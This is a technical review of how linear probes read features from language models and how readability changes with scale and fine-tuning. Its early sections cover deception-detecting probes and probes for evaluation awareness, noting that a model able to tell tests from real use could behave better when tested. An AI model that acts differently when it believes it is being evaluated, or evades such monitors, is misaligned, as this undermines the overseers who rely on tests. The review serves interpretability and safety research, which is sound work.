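Training a direction on varied datasets may not help below some minimum model size. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect answers. Training these directions on three datasets instead of one improved transfer to two other question sets by 23–42 percentage points in three instruction-tuned models with about 3 to 7 billion parameters, but by only 0.3–5.2 points in the GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models may have no shared direction, but they are also much older and had no instruction tuning, so the paper draws no conclusion about size.

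A more flexible detector than a linear probe does not solve the problem. When Anthropic fine-tuned open-weight models to judge whether they had lied, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but was only about 0.70–0.75 on other types. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (2026) recommends specialized probes for specific threats instead of a universal detector. That is sensible if the threats are known in advance, but a monitor may also have to catch a type of deception that nobody has collected examples of.

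### Awareness of being tested

Another abstract feature is whether a prompt comes from a test or a real user, which developers generally don't intend to teach. It matters because a model that can tell the difference could behave better in tests than in use. Two studies that used nearly the same method reached conflicting results on whether this feature becomes more readable as models grow.

Both studies tested transfer. They took a mass-mean direction from about 200 pairs of prompts, many of which mention testing outright, and applied it to 400 more natural prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from tests and half from deployment. Chaudhary and colleagues fitted their 2025 power law to the distance between the best layer's AUROC and 0.5. Scores of 0.3 and 0.7 therefore count as equally good, although 0.3 means that the direction ranks the new prompts in reverse.

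In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested 11 models from three families and found no such law. Depth is the best layer's position as a share of all layers. The last column shows how accurately the model answered when asked directly whether a prompt was a test.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
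|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
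| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

As model size increases, AUROC rises and falls in Qwen2.5 and only falls in Gemma 2. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model has the highest AUROC. It performed near chance when asked directly, although it gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

Testing only a few sizes per family can hide this kind of irregularity. The six Qwen2.5 models form fifteen pairs, and AUROC rises with size in seven of them and falls in the other eight, so a study of only two models could find either trend. Pooling families can also create a trend that no single family shows. Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen2.5 32B score 0.660, 0.754 and 0.730, which looks like a rise followed by a plateau, even though AUROC falls with size throughout Gemma 2 and between those two Qwen models.

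Some of the irregularity is probably noise. With 200 prompts of each type, an AUROC near 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.025, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models means little. The drop of 0.102 from 3B to 7B is less likely to be noise.

The choice of model families also mattered. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis because they suspected its training data included test material, and their own Qwen results did not rise with size. They covered Gemma 3 more fully, testing five sizes, and the largest was an outlier from the trend. Manek found no sign that the models had memorized the test prompts, though less direct exposure remains possible. The evidence for a general power law is therefore weak, and the original study already contained some of the exceptions.

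Manek gives more attention to the position of the best layer, which moved from the end of the network in the smaller Qwen and Gemma models to an earlier point in the largest. In Qwen, this shift more likely reflects a less abstract representation of the distinction. Manek's probe reads the input to each layer, and a depth of 0.021 in a 48-layer model is the first layer, whose input is the token embeddings. No information has moved between tokens by then, so the average over a prompt reflects only which tokens it contains. In the 32B model, the best layer was the second of 64. These early positions make it less likely that Qwen fits one interpretation Manek offers, that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt that is available early.

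In both models, the direction transferred best where it could use little more than vocabulary. Later layers may still contain an abstract representation that a direction fitted on such artificial pairs did not capture.

The reasons that models give for their judgements suggest instead that larger models use more abstract cues. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to decide whether prompts were tests and explain why. Over 90% of the reasons from models below 5 billion parameters concerned format or artificial-looking details. For the 12B Gemma 3 and the medium-sized Phi-3, about 60% did, and about 35% referred to known benchmarks or the apparent purpose of the prompt.

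An estimate of each token's influence on the answer was consistent with this. The top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the influence in the smaller Phi-3 model and about 45% in the larger one. But a model's explanation need not match how it reached its answer, and a larger model may just be better at producing sophisticated explanations. Recognizing a benchmark from memory also differs from understanding that a prompt is a test.

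Directions for evaluation awareness have not transferred well to other data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether four existing directions could predict when a model would emit a marker of evaluation awareness. Each direction's median AUROC across four benchmarks was between 0.45 and 0.56. One direction reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but all four were below chance on WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

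## Why larger models make more features linearly readable

Many features become easier to read as models grow, although some, such as awareness of being tested, show no clear trend. Three explanations have some supporting evidence. Larger models have more room to keep features apart, they retain more of what they learn from rare examples, and they may arrange their activations more closely around predicting the next token. Researchers have tested the rare-example explanation by training language models from scratch with the supposed cause changed. For the other two, the evidence from language models is correlational.

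### Crosstalk between features

In the toy model of film reviews, sentiment and length shared two dimensions, and the probe (1, −1) read sentiment while ignoring length. This no longer works if a third feature, such as whether the film is a comedy, has to share the same two dimensions. Suppose the model spaces the three features evenly, so that positive sentiment adds (1, 0), a long text adds (−0.5, 0.87) and a comedy adds (−0.5, −0.87). A probe for one feature can ignore the other two only if it is perpendicular to both of their vectors, and in two dimensions only (0, 0) is. If each probe uses the vector that stores its feature, the readings are as follows.

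| Features present | Sentiment probe | Length probe | Comedy probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Positive, long | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Positive, long, comedy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe for feature i gives the reading

Σ zⱼ (bᵢ · aⱼ),

where zⱼ is the value of feature j, aⱼ is the vector that stores it and bᵢ is the probe vector. Every term except the one for feature i itself is interference, or crosstalk. A threshold of 0.25 sorts the first two reviews correctly. But a long, positive review of a comedy has the same activation as a review with none of the three features, so no probe of any kind can tell them apart. Superposition works only if few of the stored features are present at once.

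Wider models have less crosstalk between features. The squared dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions averages 1/d. If k other features are present and push the reading up or down at random, their combined effect is typically about √(k/d), so doubling the width cuts it by 29%.

Crosstalk of this kind is probably not the only source of probe error. Wu and Wei's truth probe had an error of 0.18 on the smallest Qwen2.5 model, whose activation vectors have 896 numbers, and 0.056 on the largest, whose vectors have 8,192. If normally distributed crosstalk caused all of the error in the smallest model, and both models had the same number of features present, the largest model's error would be only about 0.003. Larger models may represent more features at once, which would offset some of the benefit of wider vectors. Wider vectors also can't prevent errors caused by facts a model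 doesn't know or by mislabelled examples.

In this simple form of the explanation, abstract features gain no advantage from scale over other features, because crosstalk shrinks by the same proportion for every feature. Accuracy on abstract features might still move closer to accuracy on a common surface feature such as length, but only because accuracy on the surface feature is already near its maximum.

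### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues asked how wide a layer must be to store m features, of which at most k are present in any text, so that every reading is accurate to within a fixed error ε. The answer depends on how the features are read:

- With non-linear reading, a width of order k log(m/k) is enough. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements.
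- With linear reading, a width of order k² log m is enough, and a width of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

The proof that k² log m is enough uses random vectors. In a wide enough layer, every pair has a dot product below ε/k, so k features together cause less than ε of crosstalk. The proof works for any m up to about e^(dε²/4k²), so doubling the width d squares the number of features the layer is guaranteed to hold. With four features present and an allowed error of 0.5, that number is about 3,000 at a width of 2,048 and about 9 million at a width of 4,096.

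The number of features present at once is much more restrictive. If eight of the same 9 million features are present instead of four, the layer must be four times as wide, at 16,384. Non-linear reading would need only about twice the width. Linear reading needs more because, in a narrower layer, some probe must have at least k other features that all push it in the same direction, and a text could contain exactly those k. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound also holds for yes-or-no features read with a threshold, so the same limit applies to a single neuron in the next layer as to a researcher's probe.

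These bounds cover the worst combination of features. In most texts, crosstalk partly cancels, and a probe can have a high AUROC while misreading some examples. The bounds also describe a possible arrangement of features, which training may not find.

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks to compress up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others, into a vector with far fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that shrinks a network's weights. With weak superposition, the networks stored the most frequent features cleanly and dropped the rest. With strong superposition, they stored all of the features with some overlap, and the reconstruction error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions. Frequent features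 still tended to get longer vectors.

Under weak superposition, a rare abstract feature should be unreadable until the model reaches a certain width, whereas under strong superposition it should be partly readable in every model and become gradually more readable with width. The steady fall in error on truth looks more like strong superposition, while the in-context associations that probes could barely read in Pythia models below a billion parameters look more like weak superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) reports that the width at which a toy network moves from partial to full representation grows roughly in proportion to the number of features present at once.

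The evidence from real language models is indirect. Liu and colleagues compared four open model families and found that loss, the error in predicting the next token, fell as a power law in width with an exponent of 0.91, close to the value of 1 expected under strong superposition. But they treated individual tokens as the features and examined only the final step, which turns activations into token scores. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a matching exponent does not identify the mechanism in the rest of the network, and calls for tests of whether interference predicts how loss changes with width.

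Overlap can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) found that networks place features that often occur together close to one another, especially when dimensions are scarce, because each feature then helps to reconstruct the other. If positive reviews are usually long, a narrow network could save space by storing sentiment partly along the direction for length, and a sentiment probe might then respond to length too. This would fit Li and Kim's finding that performance dropped most for grammaticality probes on the smallest models when grammaticality no longer correlated with sentence probability, but nobody has tested the connection.

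### What small models fail to retain

A probe also can't read a feature that the model never learned. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) argues that small models fail to learn rare tasks because updates from common tasks keep overwriting them.

They first trained simple linear networks on a mixture of up to 32 regression tasks. Each task depends on its own block of the 1,024 input numbers. A shared encoder compresses the input into N numbers, and a separate decoder for each task predicts the answer from them. Some tasks appear much more often than others, and within a task some features matter more than others. Huang and colleagues prove that the best encoder keeps the N features with the highest utility,

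utility = how often the task appears × how much the feature matters to it.

Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and the features of each task have importances of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, all above the 0.05 of the rare task's best feature. An encoder with N = 4 therefore learns only those four features, although it could easily learn the rare task alone. At N = 5, it also learns the rare task's first feature. In the experiments, wider networks learned the rare tasks better, as predicted, and training up to ten times longer did not reduce the loss further.

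The overwriting happens between examples of the rare task. Each batch from that task moves the encoder towards the feature the task requires. A narrow network still solves the common tasks poorly, so their updates are strong and soon reverse this movement. A wide network has nearly solved the common tasks, so their updates are weak and progress on the rare task accumulates. To test this, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for a period, such as 1,280 steps, and then supplied all the missed examples in one batch. Although the total number of examples stayed the same, longer gaps hurt learning, far more in narrow networks than in wide ones.

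The same researchers then pre-trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text mixed with examples of two invented tasks. In one task, 100 random tokens each had a hidden value from 0 to 99. Each example was two of these tokens followed by a label showing whether the first had the lower value, as in "address analyze pony", where "pony" meant yes. The other task was to add the hidden values modulo 100. The frequency of task examples ranged from about a thousand per batch to one every ten batches.

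Larger models learned tasks that appeared less often in training, and could answer for pairs not in their training data. Huang and colleagues also used linear regression to read the hidden order of the tokens from the activations, and found it better represented in larger models and in models that had seen the task more often. The spacing of examples also affected learning. When they supplied N examples every N batches, which kept the total the same, the model's loss on the task was higher for large N than for small N.

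This is the best causal evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers set both frequency and model size, and the order of the tokens can't be inferred from their characters. But the regression used only the 50 directions in which activations varied most, so it could miss an order that a small model stored only weakly. Larger models also had more attention heads, not just greater width. In the language models, Huang and colleagues measured interference but did not manipulate it separately. Updates from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the update that the comparison task needed in the 20-million-parameter model, varying by about 0.09, and an average of almost zero in the 1-billion-parameter model. A positive average would help the task, so the fluctuations fit the overwriting account better than the average does.

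The theory ranks features by frequency and usefulness, regardless of how abstract they are. Length and language are present in every text, so even small models should learn them. Inflection is also common, and probes read it well at every model size. Only larger models should learn rare features, whether abstract or on the surface, such as the spelling of an unusual name. Scale would favour abstract features only to the extent that they are rarer than surface features or less useful for predicting text. Superposition may weaken this effect. In the toy model of *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), overlap mixes the features together, which evens out how they are learned.

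### How often a fact must appear

Factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, show a similar link between frequency and linearity. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether a single linear map,

o ≈ Ws + b,

could take the activation s of a subject (France) in a middle layer to the final activation o from which the model predicts the object (Paris). They estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples. To score the map, they used it to edit a subject's activation, for instance so that the model would say Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet, and counted how often the answer changed as intended.

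Across relations, this score correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and object appeared together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues called a relation nearly perfectly linear if its score was above 0.9. In OLMo-7B, relations typically passed 0.9 once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The count was about 2,000 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, reaching that count early or late in training made little difference.

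If these thresholds depend on size, a relation that appears 2,000 times would be linear in a 7-billion-parameter model but often not in one with 1 billion, while a very common relation would be linear in both. The edits show that the models' answers depend on the activations as the map predicts, but the evidence about frequency is correlational. Merullo and colleagues did not change how often any fact appeared, and common relations may be easier for other reasons. OLMo-7B and GPT-J are close in size, yet their thresholds differ by a factor of two, so something besides parameter count must matter. Merullo and colleagues also say that three models are too few to draw conclusions about scale.

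### Geometry arranged for prediction

A language model's last step is a linear readout. The unembedding matrix takes the dot product of the final activation with one vector per token, which gives each token a score, or logit. If a feature decides between two next tokens, the final activation has to encode it in a form this matrix can read. Training therefore favors linear representations, but only of features that affect the output.

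Xu (2026), in *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction*, measured this with Subspace PGA. The method tests whether distances between activations at a given layer match distances within the subspace that the unembedding reads more closely than they match those within random subspaces of the same size. In seven Pythia models and three from other families, the match was far better than chance at each model's best layer. But in models with activation vectors of up to 1,024 dimensions, the match gradually disappeared from the late layers during training, even while predictions kept improving. In models with 2,048 dimensions or more, it lasted throughout training.

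In Pythia, this boundary falls between 410 million and 1 billion parameters, which is also where probes for in-context associations rose clearly above chance. The match in size may be a coincidence, since Xu did not test whether changing a model's alignment improves probes. Xu found that a few dominant directions in the small models had drifted away from what the unembedding reads. Removing these directions from the activations restored the alignment, so the predictive structure was still present but masked.

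A linear probe with enough labels can learn to ignore a few dominant directions, so this kind of masking should raise the number of labels a probe needs on a small model more than it raises the probe's final error. Masking could help explain why probes on larger models need fewer labels, but not why they also reach a lower final error. Mass-mean probes at the final layer, such as those Li and Kim used, would be more affected by masking because they don't correct for other variation in the activations.

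This explanation predicts that a feature, whether surface or abstract, becomes more linearly readable with scale when the next token depends on it. Acharya and colleagues' spelling results fit this well, since the last letter of a word became more readable with model size at the end of a prompt that asked for it, but not reliably at the word itself. A feature such as truth should show the largest gains in readability where the model has to judge a statement.

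Other results limit how much the explanation covers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) measured the number of dimensions closely tied to the prediction in eighteen models and found that it did not grow with model size, so larger models don't seem to give features more output-facing dimensions to occupy. Features can also keep their structure outside the output-facing dimensions. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) split a 22-dimensional subspace that a model uses for numbers into 9 dimensions that affect the scores of digit tokens and 13 that do not. The arrangement of the numbers from 0 to 99 survived in those 13 dimensions.

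Xu's later work gives another reason for caution. In November 2026, Xu replaced the paper with a new version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, and dropped the claim about scale from the main text. The new version shows that distance can be a poor measure of what matters for prediction. In ten models, Xu changed the final activation along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The directions help to separate the few most plausible tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after "She poured the milk into the". Subspace PGA compares distances, so it may miss small differences that determine the prediction.

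### Features that need more than one direction

All three explanations concern features that lie along a single direction, but some features need several. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift can split it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. Latitude and longitude can be split into two nearly independent features. The days of the week cannot, because models arrange them in a circle. With the days numbered from 0 to 6, an idealized version places day t at

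(cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7)).

A linear probe can separate any group of neighbouring days from the rest, such as the weekend from the working week. But it can't separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days, because no straight line divides the circle that way. Nor can it read the day's number along one direction, since Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle. Two linear probes together can recover the day's position on the circle, so Engels and colleagues still call such features linear, meaning that they occupy a flat, low-dimensional subspace.

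Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use the circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues also found the circles in GPT-2 small, so they are not a product of large scale. If a larger model became better at such calculations by forming a cleaner circle, a probe for the day's number might show no improvement.

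Greater capability therefore need not bring greater linearity. Training rewards correct predictions, and a model's layers can combine features non-linearly. Garg and colleagues' bounds imply that this allows more features to be present at once. Merullo and colleagues found that linearity and accuracy usually go together, with an average difference of at most 11 percentage points in the final model. But when given a few examples, OLMo-7B named a star's constellation with 84% accuracy, although the linear map for that relation scored only 44%. Those stars and constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average in the whole training set. Earlier in training, the linear map from foods to their countries of origin scored 65%, well above the model's accuracy of 42%.

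## How extractability shapes what fine-tuning learns

When two features fit the fine-tuning data equally well, as length and sentiment do in the film site's reviews, a network tends to learn the one that was easier to extract before fine-tuning. This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones. The bias can be strong enough that a network relies on an easily extracted feature even when a harder one predicts the labels better.

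### Why the easier feature wins

Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Suppose length moves an activation by 2 along one direction and sentiment moves it by 1 along a perpendicular one, so that long positive reviews sit at (2, 1) and short negative ones at (−2, −1). A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ then favours the correct label by the same margin on every training example,

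m = 2w₁ + w₂,

and each step adds 2ηg to w₁ and ηg to w₂, where η is the step size and

g = 1 / (1 + eᵐ).

If both weights start at zero, w₁ is always twice w₂, so length contributes four times as much to the margin as sentiment does. The factor g starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.007 when the margin reaches 5. Both weights then nearly stop changing, because little error remains. On a short positive review, at (−2, 1), length still outweighs sentiment, so the model predicts a negative label.

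In a network with several layers, length's lead over sentiment compounds. If each feature reaches the output through two successive weights, the gradient of each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both grow in proportion to their current size. With all four weights starting at 0.1, sentiment contributes 0.16 to the margin by the time length contributes 5. For the same features, the ratio is now 32 instead of 4.

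### Cues that beat better features

Small networks behave much like this calculation. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image classifiers on pictures of coloured, textured shapes. Before training, linear probes on the networks' upper layers decoded colour best, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, training left colour much easier to decode than shape. When shape and texture both predicted it perfectly, shape was easier to decode than texture. The feature that was harder to decode sometimes became less decodable than it had been before training, even though it predicted every label.

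In a second experiment, Hermann and Lampinen gave a five-layer network 32 binary inputs. Half of them carried a feature that a linear classifier could read, and the other half carried one that required an exclusive or (XOR). The XOR of two inputs is true if exactly one of them is true, so neither input predicts it alone and no weighted sum reproduces it. The XOR feature matched the label in 90% of the examples, but the network relied more on the linear feature once the linear feature matched the label in 80%. The network had only 256 training examples from which to learn the harder XOR feature, so this 80% threshold may be different for larger datasets.

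*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proved a similar result for a network with one hidden layer. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either 1 or −1. The label is the XOR of the first two, y = −x₁x₂. The third, x₃, is a cue that equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining numbers are noise.

Early in training, the weights on the cue, x₃, grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule can grow at a comparable rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d. The network soon predicts almost entirely from the cue. In the second and longer phase, the cue's large margins shrink the gradient for the XOR rule by a factor of about e^(−γ), where γ is the average margin. The proof uses enough data for the network to learn XOR if there were no cue, but with the cue, accuracy approaches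 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% where it is wrong.

The proof requires counterexamples to become vanishingly rare as d grows. When they remain a fixed share of the data, the cue's weights can overshoot and shrink again, and in simulations with enough counterexamples some neurons then learned the XOR rule. For a single idealized neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar estimate that the rule overtakes the cue after a training time of

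ln(√γ* / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*), with γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

where w₀ is the initial weight on the rule. If w₀ is 0.01, this gives about 13 units of time when 10% of the examples are counterexamples, 59 when 1% are and 404 when 0.1% are. A cue that is almost always right can thus delay the better rule for a very long time without blocking it permanently.

All these networks started from random weights. A pre-trained language model may already represent a feature along a single direction in its activations, even if computing that feature from the words would be as hard as XOR. Which features are easy to learn then depends on pre-training.

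### Predicting the choice in language models

Lovering and colleagues started from a puzzling mistake that BERT made after fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another. It treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer", apparently because the two contain the same words. Yet probes could recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. The training data also contained evidence against the shortcut, since 10% of the pairs with such overlap were not labeled "entailment".

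To study the choice under control, they generated sentences with a target feature, which always determined the label, and a spurious cue. The targets came from three areas of grammar:

- agreement between subject and verb;
- words such as "ever" that need a suitable context, as in "no girl ever played";
- sentences with a missing object, as in "I know what you recognized".

The cues included length, tense and the presence of particular words, and there were 20 pairs of target and cue. Each training set began as 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither. Lovering and colleagues then added counterexamples, which contained the cue without the target, at rates from 0% to 50%. A model that had learned the cue would misclassify these sentences in the test.

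For each model, Lovering and colleagues compared the ratio MDL(cue)/MDL(target) across the 20 pairs with the average test score (an F-score, which is 1 for perfect classification) and with the lowest rate of counterexamples at which the score exceeded 0.99. The table gives the rank correlations. Those with the test score come from Lovering and colleagues' own summary of the work. The last column uses the cue's MDL alone.

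| Model | Ratio and test score | Ratio and counterexamples needed | Cue's MDL and counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.83 | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| BERT | 0.79 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| GPT-2 | 0.73 | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| T5 | 0.57 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.14 | −0.58 | −0.49 |

The easier the target was to extract relative to the cue, the better the four pre-trained models did and the fewer counterexamples they needed. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, they often learned it without counterexamples, even though the cue fit the training data just as well.

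The LSTM's correlation of 0.14 is weak evidence against the pattern. This older type of network had pre-trained word vectors but no pre-training on whole sentences, and it could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even without a competing cue. Its correlation with the number of counterexamples needed is also similar to the other models'. The differences among the pre-trained models are not informative either, because with 20 pairs, a correlation of 0.57 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

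For RoBERTa, BERT and GPT-2, the cue's MDL predicts the number of counterexamples almost as well as the ratio does, so the main danger in these data was an unusually easy cue. This may be specific to the 20 cue-target pairs, because the cues may have varied in difficulty more than the targets did.

Lovering and colleagues note that they did not show causation. That would have required changing a feature's extractability before fine-tuning, for instance by first training the model on another task, and checking whether this changed which feature the model used. Because their MDL reflects how easily the whole network learns each feature, the correlations show only that when both features are available, a network tends to use the one it learns faster in isolation. This is less surprising than if measurements of fixed activations had predicted which feature the network would use.

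An experiment with artificial data comes closer to testing causation. An LSTM classified lists of ten numbers, and the cue was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy to extract, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples. When the target was that the first number equals the last, which has an MDL about a thousand times the cue's, the network still failed with far more counterexamples. Only the target changed between these runs, but changing the target alters more than extractability.

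### Representing a feature and preferring it

A model can represent a feature well enough to learn it from clear data but still rely on a different feature when the data are ambiguous. Warstadt and colleagues measured how much more pre-training a model needs before it relies on the first feature in ambiguous cases too. They trained twelve RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion.

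In control tests, each model was fine-tuned on data that only one feature could explain. Most models did almost perfectly on both grammatical and surface features, even with sentences from new templates. The main exceptions were two grammatical features that models pre-trained on fewer than 100 million words learned poorly.

They then paired each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features. In one of the resulting 20 tasks, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contained the word "the", while the negative ones had neither. Each test sentence had only one of the two features. When the training data contained no counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base followed the grammatical feature with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface feature. The other models showed a clear overall bias toward surface features.

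The models with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples to switch.

| Words in pre-training | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | switch incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million and 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | switch already under way at 0% |

For one pair, ten counterexamples among 10,000 training sentences were enough to make RoBERTa-base follow the grammatical rule.

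A difference in extractability may explain part of this gap between representing a feature and preferring it. The control tests could not detect such a difference because their scores were saturated. Pre-training could keep making grammatical features easier to extract long after accuracy has levelled off. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure codelength, so the preference could also depend on something else.

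Some figures in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) fit the extractability explanation. The paper used linear probes on BERT to measure compression, which is higher for features that are easier to extract. In a BERT with random weights, compression was 3.0 for sentence length and 1.5 for tense. After pre-training, it was 2.2 for length and 3.1 for tense. Pre-training had reversed the order, making length, a surface feature, harder to extract and tense, a grammatical feature, easier. Similarly, most of Warstadt and colleagues' models relied more on grammatical features than on length even without counterexamples, whereas they relied much more on capitalization than on grammar.

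Warstadt and colleagues' models differed in more than the amount of training text. The researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller training sets, and RoBERTa-base was trained on news and web pages as well as the books and encyclopedia articles used for the other models. The trend is therefore good evidence that models learn to represent a feature before they learn to prefer it, but weaker evidence for how many words of training text the preference requires.

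### Rewards instead of labels

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the text it writes instead of giving it a correct answer to copy. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether the pattern Lovering and colleagues found also holds for reinforcement learning. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews to continue. A positive continuation earned a high reward when the opening had the target feature, and a negative one did when it lacked the feature. A second model scored how positive the text was.

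Two of the tasks used the same features with their roles reversed.

| Target | Cue | MDL(cue) | MDL(target) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces near the start | 897 | 159 | 5.64 |

When the target was the dash, GPT-2 earned high rewards without any counterexamples. When the target was the number of spaces, half of the training prompts had to be counterexamples before GPT-2 did well on prompts that had only the cue. Two tasks with ratios in between, 0.65 and 0.57, needed counterexamples in 1% and 5% of the training prompts, respectively.

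Even at 50%, the high reward on prompts with only the cue does not show that GPT-2 had learned to count spaces. Negative text is the right response to those prompts, and GPT-2 had probably learned to write it whatever the prompt, since the reward dropped sharply on prompts with both features.

Reversing the two features' roles is a cleaner comparison than a correlation across unrelated pairs, because the features stay the same. The main experiment had only six tasks, though, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which GPT-2 did badly on prompts with neither feature. They got similar results with a larger version of GPT-2, but they reused the smaller model's MDL values, so the comparison can't show whether relative extractability differed between the two models.

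### Debiased models still encode the cue

If an easy cue leads a model astray, one might expect a successful correction to make the cue harder to read. Mendelson and Belinkov found that the opposite often happens. They studied several methods in which a deliberately weak model first learns the shortcuts. One method then trains the main model with the loss

−(1 − p)^γ log q,

where p and q are the probabilities that the weak and the main model assign to the correct label. If γ is 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of only 0.01, so the main model learns mostly from examples that the shortcuts don't explain.

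One shortcut was to assume that a sentence implies any run of words inside it. "The critic behind the actor laughed" contains "the actor laughed" but does not imply it. The table compares how easily a linear probe could detect such pairs with how often BERT avoided the mistake after training on MNLI, an entailment dataset. The last row shows the most successful method.

| BERT version | Compression of the cue | Accuracy on misleading pairs |
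|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
| Pre-trained | 1.9 | not tested |
| Fine-tuned | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned with debiasing | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the cue easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still, even though the debiased model relied on it much less. Stronger debiasing (a larger γ) also increased the cue's compression, where higher compression means easier extraction. Across methods, robustness and compression correlated positively in six of seven combinations of cue and dataset, at 0.29 to 0.76. The exception was negation words on MNLI, at −0.26. Each correlation covers only six to eight models. On another dataset, two methods made BERT more robust but lowered this cue's compression, so debiasing doesn't always make a cue easier to extract.

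A model plausibly has to detect overlapping words to treat such pairs with more care, but Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this explanation. Their result doesn't contradict that of Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before the model had learned the task. If a cue is easy to extract at that point, the model may come to rely on it during training. After training, the same measurement can't distinguish a model that follows the cue from one that has learned to discount it.

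### What fine-tuning leaves in place

A model can retain abilities it no longer uses, just as it can retain cues. A common view is that fine-tuning often adds a "wrapper", a relatively small change that affects when the model uses its existing abilities but leaves them mostly intact. Full fine-tuning mainly amplifies the directions that a weight matrix already amplified most, which fits this view.

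Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model to classify the sentiment of film reviews, but added a marker to the start of every negative review in the training data. The original model could already classify reviews with about 87% accuracy. After fine-tuning, accuracy fell to about 51% on test data in which the marker was uninformative. The model had learned to follow the marker, even though sentiment also fitted the training labels and the model could already detect it. Accuracy returned as Sun and Troitskii shrank the change in the weights towards zero. This does not show that the fine-tuned model had retained the ability, because removing the whole change restores the original model by definition.
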